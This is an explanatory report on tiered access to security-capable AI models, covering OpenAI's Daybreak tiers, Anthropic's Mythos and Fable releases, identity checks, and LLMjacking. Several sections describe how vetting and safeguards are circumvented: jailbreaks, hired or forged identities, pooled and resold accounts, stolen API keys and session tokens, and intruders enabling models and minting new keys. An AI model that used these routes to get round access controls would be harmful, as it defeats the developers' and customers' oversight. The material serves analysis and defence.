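People with Blue can use GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra only as the public does, unless their organisation also holds Red approval. In that case, they can get fewer refusals on those models.

A Blue customer often has to choose between OpenAI's newest general model with standard safeguards and an older or smaller one with fewer refusals. This is likely to change, because OpenAI told Blue customers in mid-November that it was working to reduce Astra's refusals for their tier.

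### The further approval for GPT-6 Cyber

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, is a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. An organisation with Red needs OpenAI's separate approval to use it. OpenAI must also verify the organisation's security setup, which by default includes a list of network addresses from which requests may come. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reported that selected Red customers would get the model first and that all approved Red customers would get it in the following weeks. OpenAI still required the separate approval at the end of November.

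OpenAI's tests suggest that the extra approval gives users a more capable model, as well as one that refuses less. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test of attacking systems remotely. Astra under Blue refused every task, so that result doesn't measure Astra's ability. On a test of web penetration testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the relevant flaws, against 32% for Astra. If those figures hold up, someone who got past Astra's safeguards would have a large part of what GPT-6 Cyber offers, though not all of it. IBTimes Australia notes that there has been little independent verification so far.

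Some requests stay blocked even for these customers. OpenAI limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure or essential services, and checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do.

### Who may apply

An individual can apply for Blue if they are at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, pass an identity check and protect the account with a hardware security key. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI says some may have it as an exception. Companies and governments have their own application routes. Any employee can start a company's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions.

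OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks and how much the applicant could strengthen security for others. The last criterion favours organisations whose security fixes reach many people, and is separate from whether the applicant is trustworthy. A contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access.

Customers who buy OpenAI's models through Amazon still need OpenAI's approval, and AWS's *Daybreak Red* also restricts GPT-5.6 Cyber to customers who are eligible on Amazon's side. These customers also have fewer models to choose from, as OpenAI's instructions for Amazon Bedrock list GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue and GPT-5.6 Cyber for Red, with no GPT-6 model for either.

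### From approval to a single request

Suppose a company that sells accounting software already uses an OpenAI model in its customer chatbot. Its security team now wants to use Blue to look for flaws in the company's own code.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company first submits an application form. Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the contact named in the form and checks the business. After that, OpenAI decides whether the company is eligible and suitable, and for which tier. If OpenAI approves the Blue tier, the administrator gets a welcome email, but OpenAI leaves the new permission off until the customer turns it on.

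OpenAI lets customers divide their API account into projects, each with its own settings and keys. Daybreak is only for a customer's internal security work, and if a company turned Blue on for its public chatbot, anyone who used the chatbot could benefit from the reduced refusals. The owner of the company's API account therefore creates a separate project, perhaps called "code-audit", and turns Blue on only there. Someone who manages only the project cannot change this setting, and nobody can turn Blue on for the account's default project. A change to the setting can take about 15 minutes to work.

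The security team then creates an API key in the code-audit project and gives it to the program that will send the requests. The chatbot's old key would not work because it belongs to a different project, even though the same company pays for both. Each request names a model, in this case GPT-6 Sol, and has a field set to "daybreak_blue". The team can set the field to "standard" when it wants ordinary safeguards.

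These settings have to match. If the team changed the model's name to GPT-6 Astra, it would get standard safeguards, because the company has no Red approval. If the team asked for GPT-6 Cyber, it would have no access. The field can only select a permission that the project already has.

Now suppose the team asks GPT-6 Sol to write a working exploit to prove that a flaw in the company's login page is real. Even if the account, project, key and field are all correct and the team owns the system it wants to test, one of the remaining filters may block the request, or the model may decline it. In a sample refusal that OpenAI gives to customers, the model declines to build the exploit but offers to write a tool that checks for the flaw and to give advice on detecting attacks and making repairs.

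A refusal looks much the same whether the request was too risky for the tier or someone used a key from the wrong project. To find out which, a team has to check the settings one by one, and then contact OpenAI support if the request was clearly defensive.

Employees can also use Blue by signing in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. To allow this, an administrator gives the permission to a role, such as "security engineer", and assigns people to that role. Each person also has to switch on Daybreak before making a request. The permission here depends on which employee has signed in, whereas an API key's permission depends on its project, so any program or colleague with the code-audit key can use what that project allows. Separate projects limit the damage from a lost key, because a copy of the chatbot's key would give access only with the ordinary safeguards in place.

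### One Anthropic model under two names

In April 2026, Anthropic gave some 40 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its first restricted programme. It released no version of the model to the public, not even one with strict filters. This arrangement was simple to describe, but defenders outside the group gained nothing directly from the model.

In June Anthropic changed the design. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, though their separate names make the arrangement look more like GPT-6 Cyber than it is. It is closer to GPT-6 Sol with and without Blue, where approval reduces the safeguards around a model that everyone can use. OpenAI uses one name for both versions and records the difference in the customer's permissions.

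Because Fable 5 and Mythos share a model, Anthropic can offer the public most of what that model can do, including all the work unrelated to security. But safeguards are then the main thing separating a Fable user from the abilities of Mythos. Someone who defeated all of them would, in effect, have the restricted model. Mythos Preview had no public version to attack.

Anthropic widened access again in August. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reported that enterprise security teams could use Mythos 5 to scan for vulnerabilities, with safeguards and required human review. A company that mainly needs its code checked may not need unrestricted use of the model, so access for a defined task can serve more customers at less risk. The drawback of human review is that a scan may produce findings faster than a small security team can read them.

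Google also initially limited access to a frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on September 30, 2026. This resembles OpenAI's June preview of GPT-5.6 more than it resembles Daybreak, because it concerns who gets a general-purpose model early. It does not by itself establish a permanent tier for people with special qualifications.

| Access | Who is eligible | What it unlocks | What stays blocked | Who decides |
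|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Verified adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | Cyber models; in most cases, fewer refusals on Astra and newer models | OpenAI, then the customer's administrators |
| Daybreak Red | Companies, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on Astra and newer models; GPT-5.6 Cyber | GPT-6 Cyber; some high-risk requests | OpenAI, then the customer's administrators |
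| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected organisations that hold Red | OpenAI's specialised GPT-6 security model | Requests that could severely harm essential services; use in customers' products | OpenAI, by separate approval |
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Some 40 selected organisations | Claude Mythos Preview | The whole model, for everyone else | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | The public, where Anthropic sells access | A general-purpose model with strict filters | Harmful and ambiguous security requests, and some harmless ones | Anthropic sets the filters |
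| Claude Mythos 5 | Trusted partners; enterprise security teams since August | The model behind Fable 5, with fewer safeguards | Requests caught by the remaining safeguards | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon at launch | A limited group | A new general-purpose model | The whole model, for everyone else | Google |

### Who should draw the lines

The companies in the table set most of the rules for their own products. Toh and Jain call this self-assignment and consider it fast but not independently verified. Legal thresholds would have more authority, but they tend to be crude, and lawmakers set them slowly. Toh and Jain therefore prefer to have an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, publish criteria and check the developer's evidence.

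Under the proposed scheme, the body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating on any of these would decide the tier, so a company could not get a highly capable frontier model into the open tier by calling it a teaching aid.

Toh and Jain would reserve frontier systems for vetted organisations and purposes, but current practice is far from this, as Astra shows. OpenAI has rated the model "Critical" for cyber risk, yet sells it widely and restricts part of what it will do. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a broad release in which cyber capabilities vary by user.

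The disagreement is largely about how well refusals work. If they hold, millions of people can use Astra for writing, research and ordinary programming at little added risk, and reserving it for vetted organisations would waste most of its value. If determined attackers can get past them, the label on the public version means little. The June jailbreak of Fable 5 is only weak evidence that they can, since it gave attackers so little. An outside body with no product to sell could at least test the safeguards, but it would need to work quickly, since OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about three months.

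### A small group or a large one

OpenAI's cybersecurity action plan lists "democratizing cyber defense" and "preserving visibility and control in deployment" among its five pillars. Admitting more defenders to an access programme advances the first aim but makes it harder for OpenAI to see and control how they use its models.

The work of monitoring access grows with the number of member organisations. Suppose each member causes one alert a week, which takes an employee of the developer half an hour to investigate. Forty members would create 20 hours of work a week, or half of one full-time job, while 4,000 would create 2,000 hours, or about 50 full-time jobs. A developer with that many members will probably leave most of the monitoring to software and have employees look closely only at the worst alerts. It will also know much less about what is normal for each member, so it may not notice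 when someone else starts using a member's account.

The number of member organisations understates how many people have access, because a single large member may give access to hundreds of employees and contractors. A short list of members is still easier to monitor than a long one, but it does not rule out unauthorised use, as the Mythos Preview incident in April showed.

Data agreements can also make monitoring harder, because some business customers arrange for OpenAI not to retain their requests. If those customers want to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most dangerous model, OpenAI generally requires them to also set up Private Safety Processing, which ordinary customers can avoid.

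One argument for giving more people access is that attackers do not need approval for the tools they use. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The August test results make this complaint credible for advanced work, where Blue barely reduced refusals. The complaint is weaker for routine defence, which OpenAI designed Blue for.

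The two groups can differ in size from model to model, and at OpenAI they do. The company says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, while GPT-6 Cyber started with a few selected customers. This is a sensible way to divide the risk if Blue is useful enough that most defenders don't need Red. If it isn't, OpenAI will face pressure to admit more people to Red, and the closely watched group will grow.

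A developer can also help people without giving them accounts. Under OpenAI's partner programme, described by Cyber Daily, approved security firms build Blue or Red into their own services. A hospital could then hire one of these firms instead of applying for access and learning to use the model. OpenAI has fewer customers to vet this way, but it has to trust each partner to supervise work for clients OpenAI may not know. The partner programme is therefore separate from ordinary Daybreak approval, which prohibits customers from passing access on to anyone else. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources.

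Volunteers who maintain open-source software are harder to fit into these tiers. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the open-source projects those companies depend on have no such budgets. This criticism is partly unfair to Daybreak, since a volunteer can apply for Blue as an individual. But Red is for organisations, so a maintainer working alone generally can't use the models that are best at finding flaws in the project.

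OpenAI runs GPT-6 Cyber on behalf of open-source maintainers, so they can benefit from the model without having access to it. The Vanguard USA reports that the company is finding and fixing flaws in open-source code for free, and that its search of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, cost $1.2 million. OpenAI sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. The maintainers still had to check the patches, and OpenAI chose which code to search.

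## What identity verification establishes

A woman applies for access to a model that refuses fewer requests, submits a photograph of her passport and writes that she tests hospital networks for a living. To approve her, the developer has to believe that the passport is genuine, that it belongs to her, that she really does test hospital networks, and that she will use the model to protect them. Each claim is harder to check than the one before. Software can compare her face with the passport photograph, but nobody can check in advance how she will use the model.

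### What each check supports

OpenAI and Anthropic both check identities through Persona. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists what an individual needs: a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and possibly a live selfie taken with a phone. Anthropic does not accept scans, screenshots, digital IDs, student cards or employee badges. OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device when individuals want fewer refusals on security work, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

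A check of this kind gives fairly good evidence that the document is real and that its owner was holding the phone, but no evidence about the owner's job. A passport also shows nationality, which Anthropic had no way to establish before the June shutdown of Claude Fable 5. A driving licence usually doesn't show it, so even verifying every customer might not have established their nationalities.

Companies go through a different check. Anthropic collects the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, along with the ID of the person applying. OpenAI's equivalent, which Persona also carries out, is called "Know Your Business". The registration number shows that a company exists, but the developer determines in its own review whether the company does any security work.

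Neither developer vets every employee who will use a company's access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a company applies once, and its administrators then decide which employees get seats. This is sensible because an employer has interviewed its staff and sees their work every day. If the employer is genuine, its confirmation is probably the best available evidence that someone does the job they claim to do.

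A professional certificate, such as a permit to handle dangerous pathogens, shows that an institution once trained or assessed someone. It doesn't show what that person does now or, without an identity check, that the applicant is the person named. Certificates are also less useful in computer security than in biology, since many good researchers find flaws without any formal qualification. Anthropic requires applicants to describe their security work and declare that they have certain protections in place, but it doesn't require a certificate.

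Applicants can lie about how they plan to use a model, but the developer can later compare what they said with what they do. If a company said it would review its own code and then starts probing other people's networks, the developer has a reason to investigate. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access.

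| Check | Is the document real? | Is this its owner? | Do they do this work? | Will they use the model well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document and selfie | Good evidence | Good evidence, at the time of the check | No evidence | No evidence, but may deter misuse |
| Employer or institution | Only if the employer checked | Only if the employer checked | Good evidence, if the employer is genuine | Little evidence, but someone can supervise |
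| Professional certificate | Needs an identity check | Needs an identity check | Evidence of training, not of current work | Little evidence |
| Statement of intended use | No evidence | No evidence | A claim to compare with later activity | A promise |

No check in the table gives good evidence about future conduct, so developers rely on the applicant's circumstances instead. Anthropic considers the laws an organisation operates under, whether someone could force it to hand over its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. For Specialized Access, the highest tier, it reviews every new organisation in depth with the US government. These factors help estimate the chance that access will end up with someone else, but they don't reveal whether a particular employee has bad intentions.

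OpenAI decides on access separately from the identity check, which can confuse applicants. In a thread on its community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user had passed Persona's check but still could not get access. The reply was that support staff could not override or explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals. OpenAI has since allowed further attempts in some cases, but support staff still cannot override or explain a refusal.

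### What developers borrowed from banks

Banks must find out who a customer is before opening an account, a duty called "know your customer" (KYC). A blog post about Anthropic's restrictions, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, divides this duty into three parts. A bank attaches a real identity to each account, establishes what activity is normal for that customer, and looks more closely at riskier customers. According to the post, Anthropic's programme has a counterpart to each.

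Identity checks carry over well from other industries to AI. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that banks, insurers and health services have long checked documents before high-risk transactions, and Forrester infers that Anthropic now treats some uses of AI as similarly risky. Extra scrutiny for risky customers also carries over, since security customers who want more access face a closer review.

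The comparison with banks is weaker for normal activity. The blog post likens a bank's monitoring to the filters that block suspicious requests, but those filters mostly compare a request with a category of harmful content, while a bank compares a payment with the customer's usual activity. The bank also knows the amount and the recipient's account, and can sometimes freeze the money. An AI provider sees a question about a flaw in a mail server, but it cannot see what the customer does with the answer or take the answer back.

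The law also requires banks to check customers, and someone rejected by one bank for a good reason will probably face the same questions at the next. AI developers have mostly set their own rules. Forrester expects some users to respond to ID checks by moving to a provider without them or running an open-weight model on their own computers.

Criminals pay people with clean records to open bank accounts and hand them over. The bank has a real document and face on file, but they belong to someone other than the person moving the money. AI developers now have the same problem.

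### Matching the check to the question

Wybitul proposes requiring stronger proof from users for access to more dangerous knowledge. This depends on experts dividing subjects into narrow parts. For example, Wybitul splits the handling of a dangerous pathogen into obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and operating the equipment. The experts would rate each part by how often people use that knowledge for harmless and for harmful purposes.

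The provider would not have to refuse every unverified user outright. If the system classified an answer as restricted with high confidence, it would stop and show the user which check to complete. If the classification was uncertain, the system could produce the answer but keep fuller records and review the text before releasing it.

Wybitul distinguishes two ways of using the scheme. A provider could require verification only for requests it would otherwise refuse. Nobody would be worse off, because a user who declined the check would get the same refusal as before. Or the provider could require verification for questions the model currently answers for everyone. This would make it harder to assemble a dangerous answer from innocent-looking pieces, but it would also cause honest users some inconvenience.

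Wybitul's estimate that verification for pathogen questions would affect 0.85% of queries concerns the second use. It comes from a million anonymised conversations with Claude, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. He added up the shares of topics whose names contained words such as "virus", "bacteria" or "immune", and excluded words that would produce false matches, such as "tweet". A similar count for all of biology gave 2.98%.

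The figure is useful only as a rough estimate. His word list also includes "neuro" and "cell", which would bring in plenty of biology unrelated to pathogens and make the estimate too high. But the conversations came only from the free and Pro versions of the Claude app, so they exclude laboratories and companies that use the model through the API, and those users may well ask about pathogens more often. Most people would rarely encounter the friction on any of these figures.

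At the scheme's middle level, which covers knowledge such as gene-editing protocols, a passport check establishes only who the user is, a weakness that the 0.85% doesn't reflect. Wybitul suggests ORCID, a registry of researchers, as an alternative, but anyone can register, so an entry is little proof that someone is a working scientist. Certificates are better proof at the top level, though a qualified person with bad intentions would still pass.

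### Accounts obtained without stealing one

People who cannot get an account honestly can still get one without stealing it. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), state-backed and criminal groups now seek anonymous, high-volume access to paid models. They use software to open accounts in bulk, exploit free trials, and pool many accounts. Google saw one group linked to China try to automate opening paid accounts and immediately cancelling them. Another, which had targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used tools for pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. When a provider bans one account in a pool, the group can keep using the others.

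Google's evidence is about known attackers. Most of the other evidence is about a commercial trade that sells access to people in countries where Anthropic or OpenAI does not offer it, and many of the buyers are programmers who want a better coding tool. The two groups' methods overlap, however, and a reseller has little reason to ask what a customer plans to do.

The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes research by the identity company Okta on one such reseller. The service openly said that it collected accounts with free credits, such as a $100 bonus for new Amazon cloud customers, and sold access through them at 5–15% of the official price. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users. The reseller passed each request through an account in its pool, so Anthropic could see the account but not the customer, while the reseller could read everything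 the customer typed. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* adds that Chinese-language services appear to be more numerous and much larger.

Other resellers split paid accounts among customers. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* describes subscriptions that dozens of customers share, at prices reportedly up to 93% below Anthropic's. Part of the article relies on a forum discussion whose participants disagreed, so the discount is better read as a seller's claim than as a typical price.

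Identity checks make bulk registration harder, and resellers have responded in several ways, including forgery and shell companies. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a May 2026 investigation by Zilan Qian, reports that AI services can produce fake identity documents realistic enough to pass the checks on major platforms, and that criminals can imitate a face on video. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* reports that resellers have created shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon. The article relays a South Korean newspaper's account, which cites the American outlet The Information. If it is right, these companies would have real names, addresses and registration numbers to give.

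The simplest way to pass an identity check is to hire a real person to take it. The Hong Kong journalist Francis Cheng, in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, interviewed people who had done this work in late 2026. Anthropic sells Claude in Indonesia but not in China. A 24-year-old woman answered an offer on social media, opened a Claude account with an email address and payment card supplied by brokers, and bought a subscription. She earned 16,000 rupiah, about $1, and never learned who would use the account. A university student recruited about 20 others. Each job paid about $3, of which she kept a little over $1. Some of the recruits had to pass a face check, and the job ended if they failed.

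Verification software works correctly when it passes someone recruited to open an account that a stranger in another country will use. The document is real and the face belongs to its owner, so better detection of forged documents would not help.

Similar services exist elsewhere, though the evidence is thinner. *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude*, an article on the Russian news site Life.ru, describes intermediaries who charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to verify a Claude account with the identity documents of Tajik, Kyrgyz or Uzbek citizens, whom they find on building sites and in other workplaces. Its source is a Telegram channel. In Ukraine, Highload's *Платні акаунти ChatGPT та Claude стали затребуваним товаром на підпільних форумах* reports that underground markets offer AI accounts that have already passed verification, although many accounts on those markets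 are stolen.

People sold verified or established accounts for other online services before they sold them for AI. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* lists shops that sell TikTok accounts already verified under China's real-name rules, and Google advertising accounts with an established reputation. An AI developer that introduces an identity check therefore faces sellers who already have experience supplying such accounts.

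None of these reports describes the sale of an account approved for OpenAI's Daybreak programme or for Anthropic's security tiers. An individual Daybreak applicant has to pass OpenAI's own review as well as Persona's identity check, and a villager with no history in security work would be unlikely to do so. A security researcher who needed money would have a better chance, but would also have more to lose by selling the account.

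### Errors, privacy and people left out

Verification can also fail through the developer's own error. OpenAI acknowledges in its help pages for Daybreak that its verification process had a technical issue. It corrected the fault, removed access from the affected individual accounts in the Blue tier, and told their holders to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI apologised for the disruption but did not explain there what had gone wrong or how many people were affected. The remedy suggests that some people had been given a model that refused fewer requests after a check that OpenAI no longer trusted. Any honest researchers among them lost that access through no fault of their own.

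Verification also creates sensitive records. Wybitul warns that a system linking real identities to requests could enable surveillance or leak information. Both governments and criminals would be interested in a list of named researchers and the software flaws they asked about. The check itself also collects facial data, which users can't change after a leak the way they could change a password. According to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, Persona measures the geometry of the user's face, which counts as biometric data.

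The document and selfie stay on Persona's systems rather than Anthropic's, so users have to trust a second company. Anthropic looks at the images only when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, and promises not to train models on them. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, quotes a Persona policy that lets the company keep face-scan data for up to three years after a person's last contact with Persona, depending on its client's instructions.

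In February 2026, three security researchers published an investigation of Persona. DL News' *OpenAI KYC provider accused of sharing users' crypto addresses with federal agencies* reports their claim that publicly accessible code appeared to send data to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau. Persona denies sharing customers' data outside the agreed scope, according to a second-hand paraphrase in Dataconomy. Banks must by law report suspicious activity to FinCEN, so a vendor that serves them would have reason to build such a feature, and code that can send a report does not prove that anyone sent OpenAI users' data. However, if the code was exposed as the researchers say, that is a security lapse at a company that holds images of people's passports and faces.

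Because Persona is a vendor to both OpenAI and Anthropic, a breach or an ordinary error there could affect customers of both companies. For example, someone whose document Persona's software cannot read may have trouble with two leading developers at once.

Some people cannot complete the check. OpenAI will not approve Daybreak applicants in regions that the programme does not serve. Anthropic rejects expired documents and temporary paper IDs, which are sometimes the only papers a refugee has. It offers a help form to people who have used up their attempts. Life.ru reports that Russian citizens who live permanently abroad and have paid subscriptions lost access to Claude in October after passport checks. If that account is accurate, the check used nationality as a proxy for location and excluded people living where Anthropic sells access. Requiring professional certificates would add another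 barrier, since not every country issues them.

The burden of identity checks falls mostly on honest people, because a reseller who fails a check can hire someone else to take it, while a researcher who fails has no other identity to use.

### What a verified name is worth

Even so, the trade in borrowed identities shows that verification makes each account more expensive. Anthropic attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to the three Chinese companies it accused in February 2026 of copying Claude, two months before it began asking some users for ID. Paying people to verify that many accounts at the Indonesian rate of about $3 a job would cost about $72,000, not counting subscriptions and the brokers' profit. A large company could easily afford this, but it would also need 24,000 willing people and about 1,200 recruiters as successful as the student Cheng interviewed. Organizing that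 many people would take a long time and be hard to keep secret.

There is weak evidence that tighter checks can disrupt resale. In May 2026, Life.ru's *Лавочка прикрыта*, again relying on the Telegram channel, reported that prices for resold ChatGPT subscriptions in Russia had risen sharply and that mass resale had almost stopped. OpenAI had tightened its checks on company domains, payment cards and location, and was watching for shared accounts, so the disruption can't be credited to identity documents alone. A spokesperson quoted in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* said Anthropic also treats verification as one of several ways to detect unauthorised use.

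A verified name also gives investigators somewhere to start. If the account belongs to the attacker, investigators may have the attacker's passport details. If it belongs to a hired stranger, they have a witness who may have kept the brokers' messages. But the woman in Indonesia dealt with her brokers only by text and could not have named the buyer, so a witness like her may not lead investigators to the buyer.

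Identity verification best deters people who would have to use their own names. A security consultant tempted to test the systems of a client's competitor without permission risks a career, and a record linking the request to a passport makes losing it much more likely. The same record poses very little risk to a foreign intelligence officer using a borrowed identity.

Verification also lets a developer exclude a person rather than an account. Without it, a banned user can come back with a new email address. OpenAI made this harder in 2025, when it introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted its most advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reports that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that this would tie each developer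 to a single client and make it easier to block malicious ones.

Enforcing a permanent ban requires keeping a record of the banned person indefinitely, which conflicts with the promise to keep as little personal data as possible. If a vendor deletes a face scan after three years, someone banned today could return after that with a renewed passport that has a different number, and the developer would have to recognise them by name and date of birth.

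## Why a stolen credential defeats a check made on a person

Even a perfect identity check establishes only who applied for an account. A thief who later copies the applicant's API key doesn't have to pass the check, because the provider's servers process the thief's requests as if the applicant had sent them.

### What counts as credential theft

A person steals a credential if they obtain it without the informed consent of whoever the provider issued it to. Consent obtained by deception doesn't count. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a fake website where people could supposedly join a group of AI users. Visitors pasted in data that contained an active access token, presumably without knowing what they were giving away. Using a key that a programmer published by accident is also theft, because the programmer never meant to let anyone else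 use it.

The thief usually copies the credential, so the holder still has it and may not notice the theft. A consultant would notice a missing passport at the next airport, but could work all day with no sign that someone had copied their session token.

Other kinds of misuse can look similar from outside but need different remedies. An employee who uses their own approved account to attack a competitor hasn't stolen a credential. A stronger login wouldn't prevent this, because the approved person is logging in, but closer supervision might.

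Lending or selling a key is sharing rather than theft, because the holder has agreed to its use even though the provider hasn't. The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is harder to classify. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, a private chat group got in partly by using the credentials of one member, a contractor for Anthropic. If that is right, the case is closer to sharing or insider misuse than to theft.

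A company sometimes connects a model to the internet and forgets to require a login, so anyone who finds the address can use it without a credential. The company then has no key to revoke and has to block public access instead. The security firm Sysdig uses the term LLMjacking for using someone else's access to a cloud-hosted model, whether the attacker stole a credential or found a model with no login. A thief can also use a stolen credential for other purposes, such as reading the victim's past conversations.

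Someone can jailbreak a model from their own account, but a thief using a stolen vetted account may face fewer safeguards to begin with. The thief can also try to jailbreak the model to get past any safeguards that remain.

Stealing a model's weights does more lasting damage than stealing a credential. A thief may use a stolen credential to reach the weights, but revoking the credential afterwards doesn't affect the thief's copy. SiliconANGLE reports that a healthcare organisation lost a proprietary model to a group that threatened to publish the model unless paid.

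### The argument and its exceptions

The argument that theft defeats vetting has four steps:

1. The developer gives its approval to a person or an organisation.
2. When a request arrives, the provider's computers receive a credential, and nobody checks again who is sending it.
3. A bearer credential works for anyone who presents it.
4. A thief who presents it therefore gets the permissions that the developer gave to the approved person or organisation.

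When an individual applies for Daybreak, approval goes to that person, but a company's permission belongs to a project or a role. OpenAI lets people sign in to Codex with an API key from an approved project, so a thief with that key doesn't have to impersonate any particular approved person.

OpenAI also makes an individual's approval depend on how well they protect their account. It suspends a Daybreak user's access if they turn off the required security settings, though they can remain identity-verified. This rule makes theft harder, but it doesn't confirm that the person using the account is the one OpenAI verified.

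Authentication checks a credential rather than the person using it. Under NIST's definition, controlling an authenticator counts as proof that someone is the account's owner, which is sound only while nobody else can control it.

Besides the credential, the provider sees each request's network address, time and content, and a sudden change in any of these may reveal a thief. But honest customers travel, buy new laptops and run programs on rented servers, so a new address is weak evidence of theft. Okta says in *Signing in without actually signing in* that stolen tokens and keys make abuse harder, but not impossible, to detect.

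The weakness of bearer credentials is part of their definition. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for tokens that let programs use a service, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can. The user doesn't have to prove possession of a separate cryptographic key, which is convenient because a program only has to attach the token to its request. The standard requires encryption while the token crosses the internet, but that doesn't protect a copy on an infected laptop.

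Encrypting the token doesn't prevent theft either. The Hacker News' *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (2026) reports that Okta found 2,937 encrypted tokens in one collection of stolen data, most of them from OpenAI's service. A thief without the key can't read such a token but can still present it.

A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, doesn't help once a thief has a live session token, because the service issues that token only after the user has completed every step.

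There are real exceptions to the rule that a bearer credential works for anyone:

- A credential may expire before the thief uses it.
- A customer may restrict access to a list of network addresses, so that a key copied to a computer elsewhere fails.
- A service may tie a session to one device. Google has added a way to do this to its Chrome browser, which uses a cryptographic key to link the token to the computer.

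A credential tied to a device is no longer a pure bearer credential, because a copy is useless without the device. But a thief can still try to control the device. NIST warns that malicious software on a user's computer can authenticate an attacker without the user's knowledge, and recommends requiring a deliberate act, such as pressing a button. Limiting access to a list of approved network addresses doesn't stop someone already inside the customer's network. These protections prevent many of the easier, remote forms of theft, but they don't verify who is sending a request.

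The thief is also bound by the credential's limits. An access token has a scope and a duration, and a service that follows the standard can reject a request outside that scope. In OpenAI's API, ordinary safeguards apply even to requests made with a key from a Daybreak project, unless the request selects the Daybreak setting. This might delay a thief who doesn't know what they have taken, but OpenAI explains the setting in its public help pages.

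### What different credentials give a thief

| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | What still limits the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API key | Send requests to the project's models at the customer's expense | Standard safeguards; usage and spending limits; expiry or revocation |
| API key from a project with reduced refusals | The same, with fewer refusals on approved models, and sometimes use of a restricted model | The project's approval tier; remaining safeguards; a network list, if there is one |
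| Live browser session | Use the account as the signed-in person, including saved conversations, connected tools and any special access | Logout or expiry; device binding, if the service uses it |
| Cloud administrator's credential | Switch on AI services, create more keys and accounts, and choose expensive models | The administrator's permissions; spending limits the thief cannot change; the developer's separate approval for restricted models |

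A browser session may expose more private information than an API key. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) notes that a ChatGPT account can hold sensitive personal and professional details and connect to a person's other tools. A security researcher's saved conversations might describe unfixed flaws in a client's systems, which a thief could exploit without sending the model any requests.

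An API key usually gives access only to what someone has already set up, whereas a cloud administrator can change the setup. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported in September 2024 that attackers who had been using models already available to an account had begun trying to enable new ones. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found several cases in 2026 where the victim's AI services were off until the intruder turned them on. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) points out that a company with a cloud account can therefore become a victim even if it doesn't use AI.

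A thief with an administrator's credential can also create new keys or accounts, and keep using them if the company revokes only the stolen credential. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's finding that one group tried to generate additional API keys after obtaining its first ones. Other intruders created new accounts, and one disguised an account as an internal tool for reducing bills.

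However, a cloud administrator can't approve the company for a restricted model, because the developer makes that decision. A stolen administrator credential may cost the victim far more money than a single key from a Daybreak Red project, but give the thief less help with an attack.

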